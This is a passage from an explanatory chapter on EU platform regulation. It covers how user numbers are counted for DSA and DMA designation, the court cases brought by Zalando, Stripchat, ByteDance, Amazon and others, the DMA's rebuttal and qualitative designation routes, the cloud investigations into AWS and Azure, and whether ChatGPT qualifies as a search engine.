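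Zalando estimated that it had about 30 million relevant users, based on the value of the goods that partners sold through its site. If it simply multiplied its total users by partners' share of sales, that share was a little over a third. But sales are a poor measure of exposure to third-party content. A shopper who looks at a partner's coat and then buys shoes from Zalando itself has seen such content but adds nothing to partners' sales.

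The design of the website made a better estimate difficult. Zalando and its partners sold some of the same products, and each of these had a single page with the same pictures and text for every seller. Customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size, as the Court of Justice of the European Union explains in *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025).

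The General Court ruled against Zalando on 3 September 2025. It agreed that Zalando Retail is not an online platform. However, Zalando could not tell which of its 83 million users had seen partners' offers, so the Commission could treat all of them as having seen some. A&L Goodbody notes that Zalando was free to count only the users who had seen these offers, provided it could reliably identify them.

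The ruling makes the company bear the consequences of missing data. This is reasonable, because the company designs the website and decides what to record, and it could otherwise stay off the list by measuring badly. But the list may then include a service that is below the threshold. Zalando may be an example, since nobody has established that 45 million people a month saw a partner's offer there.

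Zalando also argued that its Partner Programme was not an intermediary service, because Zalando edits partners' pictures and descriptions. The Court replied that the information still came at least partly from the sellers. Zalando further argued that the user threshold was disproportionate, because a shop with carefully chosen brands poses little risk. The Court answered that marketplaces can bring dangerous or illegal products to a large part of the EU's population.

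Zalando's most general complaint was that no common counting method exists. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, when Zalando sued, its chief executive, Robert Gentz, told the Financial Times that the Commission had judged Zalando on its visitors and other companies on their users, which he called "unequal treatment". *Classification as VLOP* reports that after the ruling, Zalando told heise online that the law is applied inconsistently without a common method.

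The Court did not think the lack of a set counting method made the law too uncertain to apply. Each provider is responsible for choosing a reliable way to count. If other companies were counting too few people, that suggested a fault in their compliance, not in the DSA. This answers Zalando's legal point, but regulators still lack comparable figures.

Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on 13 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*). It planned to challenge a "severely flawed definition" for counting users and to dispute who bears the burden of proof (Brandstätter, 2025, *Zalando to argue EU court used 'flawed definition' in DSA ruling*). The appeal, C-724/25 P, was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to *Digital Services Act: summary and links* (Peers, 2026).

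Zalando has begun to report the two parts of its business separately. The Commission's list now shows 74.5 million monthly users for retail and 26.8 million for third-party content. The second figure is far below the threshold, but Zalando remains on the list. The Commission publishes the figure without endorsing the method used to calculate it.

The ruling also affects other mixed services. Slaughter and May give the example of streaming platforms that offer users' uploads alongside licensed music. A chatbot that searches the web for some answers but not others has a similarly mixed audience.

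### How much may a company subtract?

Companies can also reduce their figures by ignoring short visits. According to *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act*, the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's discussion of the Zalando judgment, providers often count only people who stay for a minimum time, from 3 to 45 seconds. Zalando had chosen 10 seconds.

Such a difference can decide whether a service is on the list. Suppose 50 million people open a website in a month, 2% of them leave within 3 seconds, and 15% leave within 45 seconds. The site has 49 million users under the shortest minimum and 42.5 million under the longest.

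The Court accepts adjustments that remove duplicates and accidental visits, but the method must not underestimate the number of users. A provider may not leave people out merely because they:

- have no account or bought nothing;
- refused cookies;
- used the app instead of the website;
- were in a country to which the company does not deliver.

If the provider cannot remove bots or duplicates without processing more personal data, it has to accept a figure that is too high.

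The porn site Stripchat shows how much a company can reduce its own user count. Its operator, Technius, put its monthly users at 31.8 million, according to Punto Informatico's *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA*. The Commission objected that Technius had artificially lowered the figure by removing "bounce" visits, in which someone opens the site and soon leaves. The Commission put the number at about 62 million when it added Stripchat to the list in December 2023.

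Technius sued, and it continued the case after the Commission removed Stripchat from the list in May 2025. It argued that new user data proved the site should never have been listed, as Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*. The General Court ruled on 14 October 2026 (InfoEUROPA, *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión*, 2026). It found that Technius still had a legitimate interest in the case, but it upheld the Commission's method of counting. The company's own number would have put Stripchat well below the threshold.

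### The dispute over fees

The Commission also uses each service's average monthly users to calculate the annual fee it charges designated providers to cover the cost of supervising them, according to *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees*, published by the technology law society SCL. The Commission determined those averages with its own method and third-party user figures.

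Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023 and won on 10 September 2025, a week after the Zalando ruling (cases T-55/24 and T-58/24). The General Court found that the Commission had set out its method in its decisions on each company's fee, although the DSA required a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member states can block. The court did not decide whether the Commission's numbers were right. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Règlement sur les services numériques* (2025) adds that the annulled decisions stayed in effect provisionally. This gave the Commission up to 12 months to put a proper method in place.

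The lack of a counting method in a delegated act helped Meta and TikTok but not Zalando because the DSA sets different rules for fees and designation. For designation, the Commission may set a common method but does not have to, and until it does, each provider chooses its own. For fees, the Commission does the calculation, and the DSA requires it to set out the detailed method in a delegated act first. A regulator that wants to regularly replace companies' figures with its own therefore needs to check whether the law allows this, and in what form.

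The judgments also allow one service to have two different user counts. Mason Hayes & Curran explain that "active recipient" means the same thing throughout the DSA, but that the Commission may use different sources for designation and for fees, even if the resulting counts differ widely.

Both judgments went to appeal (C-744/25 P and C-745/25 P). The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), dated 31 March, shows that the Commission continued to charge fees under its 2023 delegated regulation. At the end of 2025 it levied about €54.8 million, and every provider paid on time. By the date of the report, Meta, TikTok, Google, Amazon, Zalando and Technius had nine more lawsuits pending over later fees. The report does not mention a new counting method.

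### Telegram and figures just below the line

Zalando and Stripchat were already on the list when they argued about their numbers, but a company that reports fewer than 45 million users may never have to defend its figure in court. The best-known example is the messaging app Telegram, which reported 41 million monthly users in the EU in February 2024. In its next update, that August, Telegram said only that it had significantly fewer than 45 million. The Financial Times reported the same month that the Commission was examining whether Telegram had understated its figure.

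Telegram was still not on the Commission's list on 6 November 2026. It therefore has the duties of an ordinary online platform, and the Belgian regulator supervises it because Telegram's legal representative in the EU is based in Belgium.

Telegram's figure of 41 million leaves little room for error, though it does not prove cheating. If Telegram had missed one user in eleven, its true number would have been at the threshold. As with WhatsApp, private chats do not count, but channels that anyone can follow do. The Commission could use the Zalando ruling to count everyone if Telegram could not tell which users read public channels, but Telegram probably can, because its servers deliver each channel's posts to the people who open it. Harder questions remain, such as whether to count someone who sees a channel's post only because a friend forwarded it in a private chat.

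Outsiders have little chance of checking such figures. According to Mason Hayes & Curran, the General Court noted without criticism that many providers state only that they have fewer than 45 million users. The firm takes this to mean that providers need not publish an exact number, although some regulators had suggested otherwise. If that is right, the half-yearly reports give much less early warning than they first appear to, because a service could grow from 20 million users to 44 million and publish the same statement every time.

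The Commission and the national authorities can still demand the current figure and the calculation behind it, and this power matters more than the public statement. But they have to suspect something first, and a company that publishes less gives them less reason for suspicion.

### Splitting a service to stay small

A company could also count its users correctly but divide a core platform service so that each part falls below the threshold. Article 13 of the DMA forbids this, whether the company does it by contractual, commercial, technical or any other means. If the Commission suspects such a split, it can demand any information it needs to find out, and it can designate the company despite the split.

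Tarn, the invented company from the previous chapter, had 58 million end users on its marketplace in 2026. Suppose it tried to avoid designation by moving clothing and electronics to separate websites, each with fewer than 45 million users. The Commission could still designate it, but the purpose would be hard to show because companies also separate services for ordinary commercial reasons. A threshold for training compute would need a similar rule, since a developer could divide one large training run among several subsidiaries.

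Companies sometimes want the opposite, for two services to be treated as one. Meta argued that Messenger was part of Facebook. In the same June 2026 judgment that dealt with Marketplace, the General Court held that Messenger was a separate service, partly because it has its own apps and people can use it without being active on Facebook. The Commission could count all of Messenger's users, including those who also use Facebook, and did not have to work out how many used Messenger on its own.

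Article 13 does not stop a company from genuinely shrinking a service. When Meta removed business users from Marketplace, the service lost some of its economic importance as well as its place on the list, which is consistent with the law's purpose. Splitting a service, by contrast, leaves the company as powerful as before.

The DSA has no equivalent of Article 13, even though it lists each service separately. If a provider split a large social network into two apps, each below the threshold, the Commission would have to argue that they were one platform.

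## Can a company over the threshold argue its way off the list?

A company can argue its way off the list under the DMA, but not under the DSA. Twelve services that met the DMA's thresholds have stayed off its list this way. One is Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which has more than 45 million users in the EU. By Microsoft's figures, Bing accounted for only 3.6% of all search engine activity, and Google Search was 25 times larger.

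### How a rebuttal works

Article 3(5) lets a company rebut the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, it is not a gatekeeper because of the circumstances in which its service operates. It must send these arguments with its notification and tie each to one of the three gatekeeper requirements, such as being an important gateway.

The Commission has the usual 45 working days to respond. If the arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption, it may reject them and designate the company at once. If they do, it may open a market investigation, which it should try to finish within five months. It can also accept the arguments without an investigation, as it did for Samsung's web browser in 2023. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, the Commission has told the EU's highest court that it skips the investigation when the rebuttal is particularly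 clear.

Under the preamble to the DMA, a company may only make arguments that relate directly to the thresholds, such as how far its user numbers exceed them or how important the service is within its whole category. Arguments about how to define the market and claims that the company's conduct makes the market more efficient do not count.

Tarn, the invented company with 58 million end users on its marketplace, could therefore argue that a rival marketplace was twenty times larger, but not that its rules lower prices for shoppers or that it has only a tiny share of retail trade because it also competes with high-street shops. Under ordinary competition law, the Commission has to work through such questions before it can act. Verfassungsblog's *ByteDance v. Commission* (2024) explains that the DMA relies on presumptions to avoid this long and expensive work.

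### The services that escaped

| Decision | Services | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2023 | Gmail (Alphabet), Outlook.com (Microsoft), Samsung's web browser | Accepted without an investigation | Not important gateways |
| 12 February 2024 | Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising (Microsoft), iMessage (Apple) | Market investigation | Not important gateways; Bing and Edge were far smaller than Google's search engine and browser |
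| 13 May 2024 | TikTok Ads (ByteDance), X Ads (X) | Accepted without an investigation | Not important gateways |
| 16 October 2024 | X, the social network | Market investigation | Not an important gateway |
| 5 February 2026 | Apple Ads, Apple Maps (Apple) | Accepted without an investigation | Not important gateways; few people in the EU used Apple Maps, and Apple Ads was small in online advertising |

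The reasons for the two Apple services come from Pingen (2026), in *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*.

The Commission listed another 23 services that met the thresholds: the 22 from September 2023 and Booking.com. This excludes the iPad's operating system, which missed the thresholds and was listed by another route. The twelve that stayed off the list are therefore about a third of the 35 that met the thresholds, a much larger share than the word "exceptionally" in Article 3(5) suggests.

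Rebuttals have changed the list of companies much less. Nine companies have had at least one service over the thresholds, and all but Samsung and X became gatekeepers. ByteDance, for example, kept TikTok Ads off the list of services but not TikTok, so it is still a gatekeeper.

All twelve services stayed off the list because they were not important gateways. The thresholds are probably weakest on this point. A service with 45 million users is large, but whether businesses rely on it also depends on how large its rivals are. Microsoft's browser, Edge, accounted for 5.8% of browser activity by Microsoft's own figures, and Google Chrome was ten times larger. A threshold based on market share would have excluded Edge automatically, but the Commission would have had to define each market first, which the DMA was designed to avoid.

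The Commission has also ended all five market investigations of this kind so far, including the one into X, by leaving the service off the list. Perhaps it investigates only when a company already has a strong case. Either way, the standard for opening an investigation matters a great deal. ByteDance did not get an investigation and went to court.

### ByteDance's case

ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023, and the Commission designated it on 5 September. By then TikTok had been available in the EU in its current form for five years. It had 125 million end users there in 2022, nearly three times the threshold. In court ByteDance accepted that it met all the thresholds and argued only that the Commission should have taken its rebuttal more seriously. In July 2024 the court rejected all its arguments, in the first judgment on a DMA designation (General Court, 2024).

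**Low turnover in the EU.** ByteDance passed the financial test because its worldwide value exceeded €75 billion. Its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion in each of the three years, and TikTok's European revenue was less than 5% of the group's total. ByteDance said its value came mainly from China, so it was a poor measure of the company's impact in Europe.

The court held that the Commission was wrong to dismiss the turnover figure as irrelevant. Low turnover cannot rebut the presumption on its own, because a company needs to meet only one of the two financial thresholds. But together with other evidence, it could help show that a company has only a limited presence in Europe.

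ByteDance did not have that other evidence. The court reasoned that turnover shows what a company already earns from its users, while market value shows what it may soon be able to earn. A company can also spend money made in China on expanding in Europe. ByteDance claimed that its Asian businesses faced cultural and regulatory barriers in the EU but offered no proof, and TikTok's European revenue and user numbers had been growing quickly.

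**No ecosystem.** Meta and Alphabet run many connected services, which makes it harder for users to leave and for rivals to enter. ByteDance said it had no ecosystem like this. The court agreed that this could matter, but the DMA does not require a gatekeeper to have one. ByteDance had also asserted the point without describing its European services and how they were connected. TikTok had reached about half the size of Facebook and Instagram within a few years, so the lack of an ecosystem had evidently not held it back.

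ByteDance showed that 82% of TikTok's users also used Instagram and 77% also used Facebook, which lawyers call multi-homing. Only 48% of Instagram's users and 38% of Facebook's also used TikTok. ByteDance took these figures to mean that TikTok did not lock its users in.

The difference between the two sets of percentages is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measure the same group of shared users. If 82% of TikTok's 125 million users were on Instagram, the overlap was about 103 million people. That is 48% of a network with about 214 million users, so the asymmetry may show only that Instagram was bigger. The court similarly noted that Instagram and Facebook already had large audiences when TikTok arrived.

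It also found that multi-homing was so common among social networks that hardly any of them could be gatekeepers if multi-homing were enough for a rebuttal. How intensively people used each app mattered more, and ByteDance had supplied no evidence on this. The Commission had found that people, especially the young, spent more time on TikTok than on other networks. A business that wants to reach people on TikTok needs a TikTok account, whatever other apps those people use.

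ByteDance argued that TikTok was smaller than its rivals, and pointed to Bing and Edge, which the Commission had treated more leniently because of their small share. But TikTok was about half the size of its largest rivals, whereas Edge was a tenth the size of Chrome. In court, ByteDance added a calculation in which TikTok had only 5% to 10% of the combined users of nine platforms. The court refused to consider it because ByteDance had not included it in its notification. The calculation also counted YouTube, which belongs to a different category under the DMA.

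ByteDance's evidence of low advertising revenue also failed. The Commission had wrongly called it irrelevant, but the evidence did not cover the many businesses that use TikTok without buying advertisements.

ByteDance argued that it was a challenger without an entrenched position, because Meta and Alphabet had copied its short videos with Reels and Shorts, which were growing fast. The court replied that an entrenched position can still be open to challenge. TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but it had kept growing despite the imitations. The court also gave little weight to competition from Meta and Alphabet, because both are gatekeepers themselves and the DMA is meant above all to let companies that are not gatekeepers compete.

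ByteDance also argued that designating it could protect the incumbents it was challenging, because the cost of compliance would hinder its expansion. The Commission refused to consider this argument, and the court agreed, because it concerned the aims of the law rather than any of the three presumptions. A company can therefore use Article 3(5) only to show that it is not a gatekeeper, even if regulating it would be unwise.

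The court also found that the Commission had breached ByteDance's right to be heard by concluding that the company did have an ecosystem without first giving it a chance to respond. But neither this breach nor the Commission's errors about turnover and advertising affected the result, so the court upheld the designation.

### How much proof is enough?

The company bears the burden of proof. According to the General Court, its arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is called into question. ByteDance had argued that doubts, or evidence that looked sufficient at first sight, should be enough to require an investigation. The court thought this standard too low for a law that uses the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly". But a company does not have to disprove its gatekeeper status conclusively, and its evidence need not be numerical.

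The judgment leaves some doubt about whether a company needs one argument strong enough to succeed alone or can combine several moderately good ones, a question raised in Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven*. The court said that the Commission had considered ByteDance's arguments both individually and as a whole for each presumption, but the court itself mostly assessed them one at a time and found each insufficient "in itself". A company with low turnover, no ecosystem and many users on rival apps might reasonably want the Commission to consider these facts together.

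ByteDance appealed, and the Court of Justice heard the case (C-627/24 P) on 12 May 2026. Crofts (2026), in *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*, reports the company's main argument that it needed only to "call into question" its status, not disprove it. ByteDance said Article 3(5) has two stages, in which a company first offers evidence against the presumption and the market investigation then settles whether it is a gatekeeper. It argued that the General Court had demanded at the first stage what belonged in the second. ByteDance also argued that businesses do not depend on TikTok if they can reach the same people elsewhere.

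The Commission answered that Article 3(5) contains a single standard and that the burden of proof stays with the company even during an investigation. It also claimed some discretion over whether to investigate. It repeated that multi-homing, or using several apps, does not show that people are free of lock-in.

ByteDance's two-stage reading has some appeal, because a company that must submit everything at the start cannot easily predict how much evidence the Commission will want. Wolters Kluwer makes the same point but doubts that either reading would make rebuttal much easier. The "manifestly" standard is hard to meet at whichever stage it applies.

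On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi advised the court to dismiss the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, reports that Biondi kept the standard of a "high degree of plausibility" and described it as requiring "genuinely compelling" arguments without easily identifiable weaknesses. But Biondi also concluded that if a company meets the standard, the Commission has no discretion over whether to investigate and cannot reject the company's arguments without a market investigation. The opinion covers only part of the appeal and does not bind the court, which had not yet ruled when Schrepel wrote on 19 October.

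Biondi's second point would help companies more than it may seem to, because every investigation so far has ended in the company's favour. It would also make refusals easier to challenge, because a court could check whether the evidence met the standard without deferring to the Commission's choice.

Schrepel, a critic of the DMA, objects that the "high degree of plausibility" standard has no basis in earlier law. A search of 1,061 EU judgments found the phrase only in the ByteDance judgment. In cases about abuse of a dominant position, the authority bears the burden of proof, and a company may offer new evidence in court. Under the DMA, the company bears the burden and must produce all its evidence at the start.

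Verfassungsblog defends the difference on three grounds: designation is not a punishment, the law needs to work quickly, and the companies concerned are rich enough to gather evidence and litigate. The first two are convincing. The third fits companies worth €75 billion, but it would be weaker for AI developers listed by training compute, because they could include much smaller firms.

### Why the DSA allows no rebuttal

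The DMA's thresholds are evidence of economic power, so it makes sense to let a company show that the evidence is misleading. Under the DSA, having 45 million users is itself the criterion. A company can argue that its service is not a platform or that its user count is wrong, as Zalando did. But if those arguments fail, it cannot avoid designation by showing that its service is safe.

Amazon challenged this rule in *Amazon EU v Commission* (T-367/23). It argued that a threshold based on size alone was unlawful, because online shops do not pose the systemic risks the DSA was written to address. It also argued that the resulting duties violated rights including its freedom to conduct a business, property rights and freedom of expression, and treated different kinds of companies the same way.

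The General Court dismissed the case on 19 November 2025. It accepted that the duties could be expensive and could require Amazon to change how it runs its store. But it held that legislators have wide discretion in such matters and could reasonably conclude that marketplaces with more than 45 million users may also pose systemic risks, for instance by spreading illegal products or harming consumers. The court found that the number of users was an objective criterion and that the interference with Amazon's rights was justified. Amazon said it would appeal.

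The court decided only whether legislators were allowed to choose a threshold without exceptions. It did not have to decide whether Amazon's store was as risky as a social network with the same number of users, and under the DSA nobody has to decide that before designation. The risk assessment comes afterwards, and a provider with few risks should have less to do. A mistaken listing therefore burdens a provider less than it would under the DMA, whose rules of conduct apply to every listed service whether or not it has caused harm.

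The DSA doesn't let companies over the threshold argue that they are exceptions, but they still go to court to dispute the user count, the category or the validity of the law. According to InfoEUROPA, Technius, the operator of Stripchat, challenged the user count, the threshold and the Commission's duty to designate, on grounds that included legal certainty and equal treatment.

### Is rebuttal worth the trouble?

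The main argument for allowing rebuttal is that the thresholds alone would have produced a much less accurate list. The Commission judged that a third of the services that met them were not important gateways. Raising the user threshold to exclude these services would also have removed some that businesses depend on. LinkedIn, for example, had only slightly more than 45 million logged-in users according to the DSA list, but the Commission considers it an important gateway under the DMA.

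Companies' arguments against designation have caused only modest delays. In seven of the twelve successful cases, the Commission accepted the arguments without an investigation. The other five services each needed an investigation of about five months. Unsuccessful arguments add almost no time, because the Commission can reject them within the normal period. For example, it designated ByteDance about nine weeks after receiving the company's notification.

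Litigation has taken far longer. The General Court used a fast-track procedure and ruled within eight months, according to a European Union press release, but ByteDance was still waiting for a final judgment more than three years after the designation. A lawsuit does not normally suspend a designation. ByteDance asked for interim measures while its case was pending, but the court refused in February 2024, so TikTok has stayed on the list throughout.

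Competitors can sue as well. On 12 February 2024, the Commission left Microsoft's Edge browser off the list because it found that Edge was not an important gateway (imgpress, *Regolamento sui mercati digitali*, 2026). Opera, a Norwegian browser company, challenged the decision, and Microsoft joined the case on the Commission's side (InfoEUROPA, *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-357/24 (Opera Norway v Commission)*, 2026). The General Court upheld the decision on 2 September 2026 (ABC Color, *Justicia europea avala excluir al navegador Edge de requisitos más duros*, 2026). More than two and a half years had passed since the Commission's decision, and the gatekeeper rules had not applied to Edge during that time.

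The Browser Choice Alliance, which campaigns for Edge's designation, objects in *EU court ruling preserves status quo* that Edge met every threshold and still received an exemption. The group is not neutral, but most of the evidence in a rebuttal does come from the company that wants to stay off the list, and a regulator with only 45 working days may find it hard to check. Opera's case at least let a court examine such an exemption, which would not have happened if only the company under review could sue.

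On balance, the DMA's experience favours allowing rebuttal wherever a threshold is only a proxy for what the law targets. Training compute is such a proxy, and the EU's AI Act also has a rebuttal clause. The procedure stays manageable because the company must submit its evidence early, the Commission has a deadline, and the list stays unchanged while lawsuits are pending.

The market investigation is the part least suited to a fast-moving field, because the service stays off the list until the investigation ends. A five-month delay matters little for a browser that has been losing to Chrome for years, but an AI developer could release a new model in that time. A law on frontier AI could list the developer immediately and remove it if its arguments succeed.

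## What happens when a firm misses the numbers or fits no category?

Rebuttals keep a service off the list when it meets the thresholds but does not belong there. A service that does belong can still be left off because its numbers are too low, as with Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, or because the law has no obvious category for it even though its numbers are high enough, as with ChatGPT.

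The DMA lets the Commission designate a firm that misses the numerical thresholds. Neither the DMA nor the DSA lets it create a new category by itself, so it must either fit the service into an existing category or ask the legislators to amend the law.

### Designation below the thresholds

Under Article 3(8) of the DMA, the Commission must designate a company that satisfies the three general requirements (significant impact, an important gateway and an entrenched position) even if it misses the figures. This is qualitative designation. Because no presumption applies, the Commission has to prove each requirement itself. It considers whichever of these factors are relevant:

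- the company's size, including turnover and market value, and its position;
- the number of business users and end users;
- network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it, and advantages from data;
- economies of scale and scope;
- lock-in, including the cost of switching to a rival;
- a conglomerate structure, or control of several stages of the same supply chain;
- other structural features of the business or service.

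The law sets no weights or minimum values for these factors, and the Commission must also consider foreseeable developments, such as a planned merger. This makes the route flexible but hard to predict. Even a company that knows whether it has 45 million users cannot check whether the Commission will think its customers are locked in.

Under Article 17, the Commission opens a market investigation and tries to send the company its preliminary findings within six months and to finish within 12. If the company seriously and persistently refuses to cooperate, the Commission can decide based on the facts it has.

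A company below the thresholds has no duty to notify anyone, so someone else has to identify it. The Commission can open an investigation on its own initiative, and three or more member states can ask for one.

The DSA has no equivalent, so a platform with 44 million users stays off its list however much harm it causes.

### The iPad's operating system

The Commission first used this route for iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system. It opened the investigation on 5 September 2023, the day it designated Apple for the iPhone's operating system and two other services. It added iPadOS to Apple's entry less than eight months later, on 29 April 2024.

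iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users. Its end users fell short of 45 million, but not by much, and the Commission expected the number to rise. It also found that Apple's range of connected products discouraged people from switching to other tablets. App developers could not easily leave either, because iPad users were attractive customers, especially for games.

This was an easy case because the shortfall was small, the company was already a gatekeeper, and the product closely resembled one already on the list. Without Article 3(8), Apple could have kept restrictions on its tablets that it had to lift on its phones.

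### Why cloud services miss the thresholds

The DMA lists cloud computing as a core platform service, but no cloud provider has met the thresholds, even though three American companies dominate the market. *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* (Manganelli, 2026), a paper for the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, estimates that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud together earn about 70% of the revenue from rented computing infrastructure. The paper attributes the missed thresholds to how the law counts users.

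The DMA's thresholds suit a service that connects two groups, such as an app store connecting developers with phone owners. Cloud computing works more like a supply chain. The provider rents servers and storage to a software company, which builds a product on them and sells it to its own customers.

Under the DMA's annex, someone counts as an end user of a cloud service only if they interact with it at least once in the month "in exchange for any type of remuneration". Manganelli takes this to require a direct commercial relationship with the cloud provider. If Tarn, the invented company with 58 million end users on its marketplace, rents its servers from AWS, then Tarn is a customer of AWS but its shoppers are not. On that reading, AWS could host most of the online shops in Europe and still have far fewer than 45 million end users.

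As more people use cloud computing through other companies' products, the gap between the official count and the number of people who depend on the provider widens. Kirkwood (2026), in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, adds that institutions often buy cloud contracts, so one contract can cover a large workforce.

The count of business users has a different fault. A cloud provider's business users are companies that offer their own cloud-based products on its infrastructure. In what Manganelli calls a perverse result, a provider that drove these companies out of business to sell its own software would have fewer business users and so be less likely to meet the threshold.

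Lowering the thresholds would have been a poor remedy because they are based on how many people use a service directly, while a cloud provider's importance comes mostly from people who use it indirectly.

### The cases against AWS and Azure

On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened two investigations into whether AWS and Azure were important gateways despite missing the thresholds (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). A third investigation asks whether the DMA's rules of conduct suit cloud computing. Staff of the Dutch competition authority joined the Commission's team for all three. The Commission did not open a case on Google Cloud, the third large provider.

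The Commission gave its preliminary view on 25 June 2026, about five weeks after the six-month target. In its view, AWS and Azure both met all three requirements for gatekeeper designation. Amazon and Microsoft were already gatekeepers for other services, which the Commission took as proof of their impact on the EU market. AWS and Azure had also led the cloud sector for many years, which supported the view that their position was entrenched.

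For the gateway requirement, the European Commission cited the services' high turnover, their large customer bases, the high cost of switching and the range of other products around them. It also cited their capacity and investment, which seemed to have significantly outpaced competitors'.

The Commission based this finding partly on AI, saying that the two providers' AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". Demand for AI was increasing demand for cloud computing, and AWS and Azure appeared to keep a large share of the increase within their own ecosystems. For example, a company might choose a provider because it offers a particular AI model, and then also store its data there. The Commission was treating AI as a reason why a strong position was getting stronger, which a count of users would not have shown.

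Foo, reporting for Reuters, called the extension to cloud infrastructure a significant expansion of the DMA into a sector critical to AI. The extension would regulate two companies that rent computing power to many AI developers, but it would not add AI models or their developers to the list.

The legal basis is open to dispute. Manganelli agrees that AWS and Azure clearly have a significant impact and an entrenched position, but argues that a service must connect businesses with end users to be a gateway. On this view, lock-in, scale and the other factors in Article 3(8) can only show that an existing gateway is important.

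The Commission could reply that a software company reaches its customers through the cloud in a practical sense, because it would lose them if its provider cut it off. But it would also lose them if its electricity supplier cut it off, and nobody would call a power company a gateway between businesses and consumers. One reason to treat cloud computing differently is that legislators put it on the DMA's list of core platform services, which would be pointless if no cloud provider could ever be a gateway.

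Manganelli suggests two better arguments. The first is that each large provider runs a marketplace that connects its customers with other companies selling software. Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry similarly connect AI model developers with businesses that use their models. The second is that the Commission could count people drawn into a provider's ecosystem through the products that other companies run on it.

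The Commission's public summary of its preliminary view relies mainly on size and lock-in and does not mention marketplaces or indirect users. If the final decision does the same, a court challenge would probably focus on that omission.

The companies have made broader objections. Stan reports that AWS said the EU already regulates cloud computing through its Data Act, which makes it easier to switch providers, and that further rules could deter investment. Microsoft described Europe's cloud sector as innovative.

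The Commission had not announced a decision by its 12-month target of 18 November 2026. Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, wrote on 6 December that the Commission had still not designated AWS and Azure, though two unnamed sources had told Reuters that it would. The delay has no legal consequence because the Commission only has to "endeavour" to meet the target.

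If the decisions come in December, Amazon and Microsoft will have until June 2027 to comply. The third investigation is due to finish in May 2027, according to Kirkwood, and could change the rules for cloud services, including those on interoperability and access to data. The companies might therefore have to prepare for one set of rules while the Commission considers another. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, supports designating the large cloud providers but argues that the EU must adapt the DMA's obligations before it can apply them effectively.

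The Commission has used the qualitative route twice, both times for companies that were already gatekeepers. This made its work much easier, because it could treat their impact on the EU market as established. No company has yet become a gatekeeper by this route alone, so the route is still unproven against newcomers.

### Companies that are not yet entrenched

A clause in the DMA extends the third requirement to newcomers that will foreseeably become entrenched in the near future. The aim is to act before a market tips, meaning before one company becomes so popular that its rivals can no longer catch up.

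The Commission has to use the qualitative route in such cases, and under Article 17(4) it may impose only part of the usual rules. It chooses from a short list, and only those obligations that are necessary to stop the company from becoming entrenched by unfair means. It could, for instance, require the company to:

- let businesses offer lower prices elsewhere;
- let users install other companies' apps and app stores;
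- make its operating system or virtual assistant work with rivals' products;
- let users take their data with them when they leave.

The Commission cannot ban such a company from ranking its own products first. Lighter rules make sense because the Commission would be acting on a forecast, and a company may be growing fast only because its product is better.

The Commission does not appear to have used this clause. All seven gatekeepers joined the list by meeting the thresholds, which include exceeding the user figures for three years. The Commission applied the full rules to iPadOS, and it has preliminarily found that AWS and Azure already have entrenched positions.

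OpenAI would be an obvious candidate. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that designation under the DMA "no longer looks far-fetched", because the Commission now treats ChatGPT as a search engine and search engines are also a core platform service. OpenAI would probably easily meet the thresholds for market value and business users. Its main obstacle is the three-year condition, which the clause for emerging gatekeepers would remove.

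The Commission would still have to show that ChatGPT's position will last. That is difficult while Google, Anthropic and others release competing models every few months. The evidence becomes stronger with time, but once it is convincing, OpenAI may already be entrenched, and the clause would then be unnecessary.

### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

ChatGPT had plenty of users. OpenAI publishes how many people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function, which looks up information on the web before answering.

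| Period | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| Six months to October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| Six months to September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Figure at the time of designation, August 2026 | 159.1 million |

The figure for March 2025 was just under the threshold of 45 million users, but it was a six-month average, so the search function had probably already passed the threshold by then. The next figure was clearly above it, and the dispute moved from the number of users to the kind of service.

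ChatGPT is a poor fit for the DSA's definition of an online platform, because a conversation normally stays between the user and the chatbot.

ChatGPT fits the definition of a search engine better, though not perfectly. Under Article 3(j), a search engine lets people enter a query on any subject to search "in principle, all websites", and returns results in any format. Vermeulen and Lemoine argued in 2023, when OpenAI was about to give ChatGPT access to the web, that it would meet this definition. OpenAI has since built search fully into the product, and people can make it the default search engine in their browser.

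The argument against treating ChatGPT as a search engine is that it does much more than search. It can write a poem or correct a computer program without visiting a website. When it does search, it writes its own answer, whereas a traditional search engine mainly directs people to what others have written. Agence Europe observed in February 2026 that ChatGPT was not strictly a search platform, so its place in the DSA's top tier remained open to question.

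A Commission source told Agence Europe that ChatGPT was like a search engine because it could send users to a website if they asked. The source said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is part of X. The Commission had said in October 2025 that the DSA could cover a large AI model that was part of a service already on the list. Under this approach, the rules for X also cover Grok, but a standalone chatbot must itself fit one of the DSA's categories.

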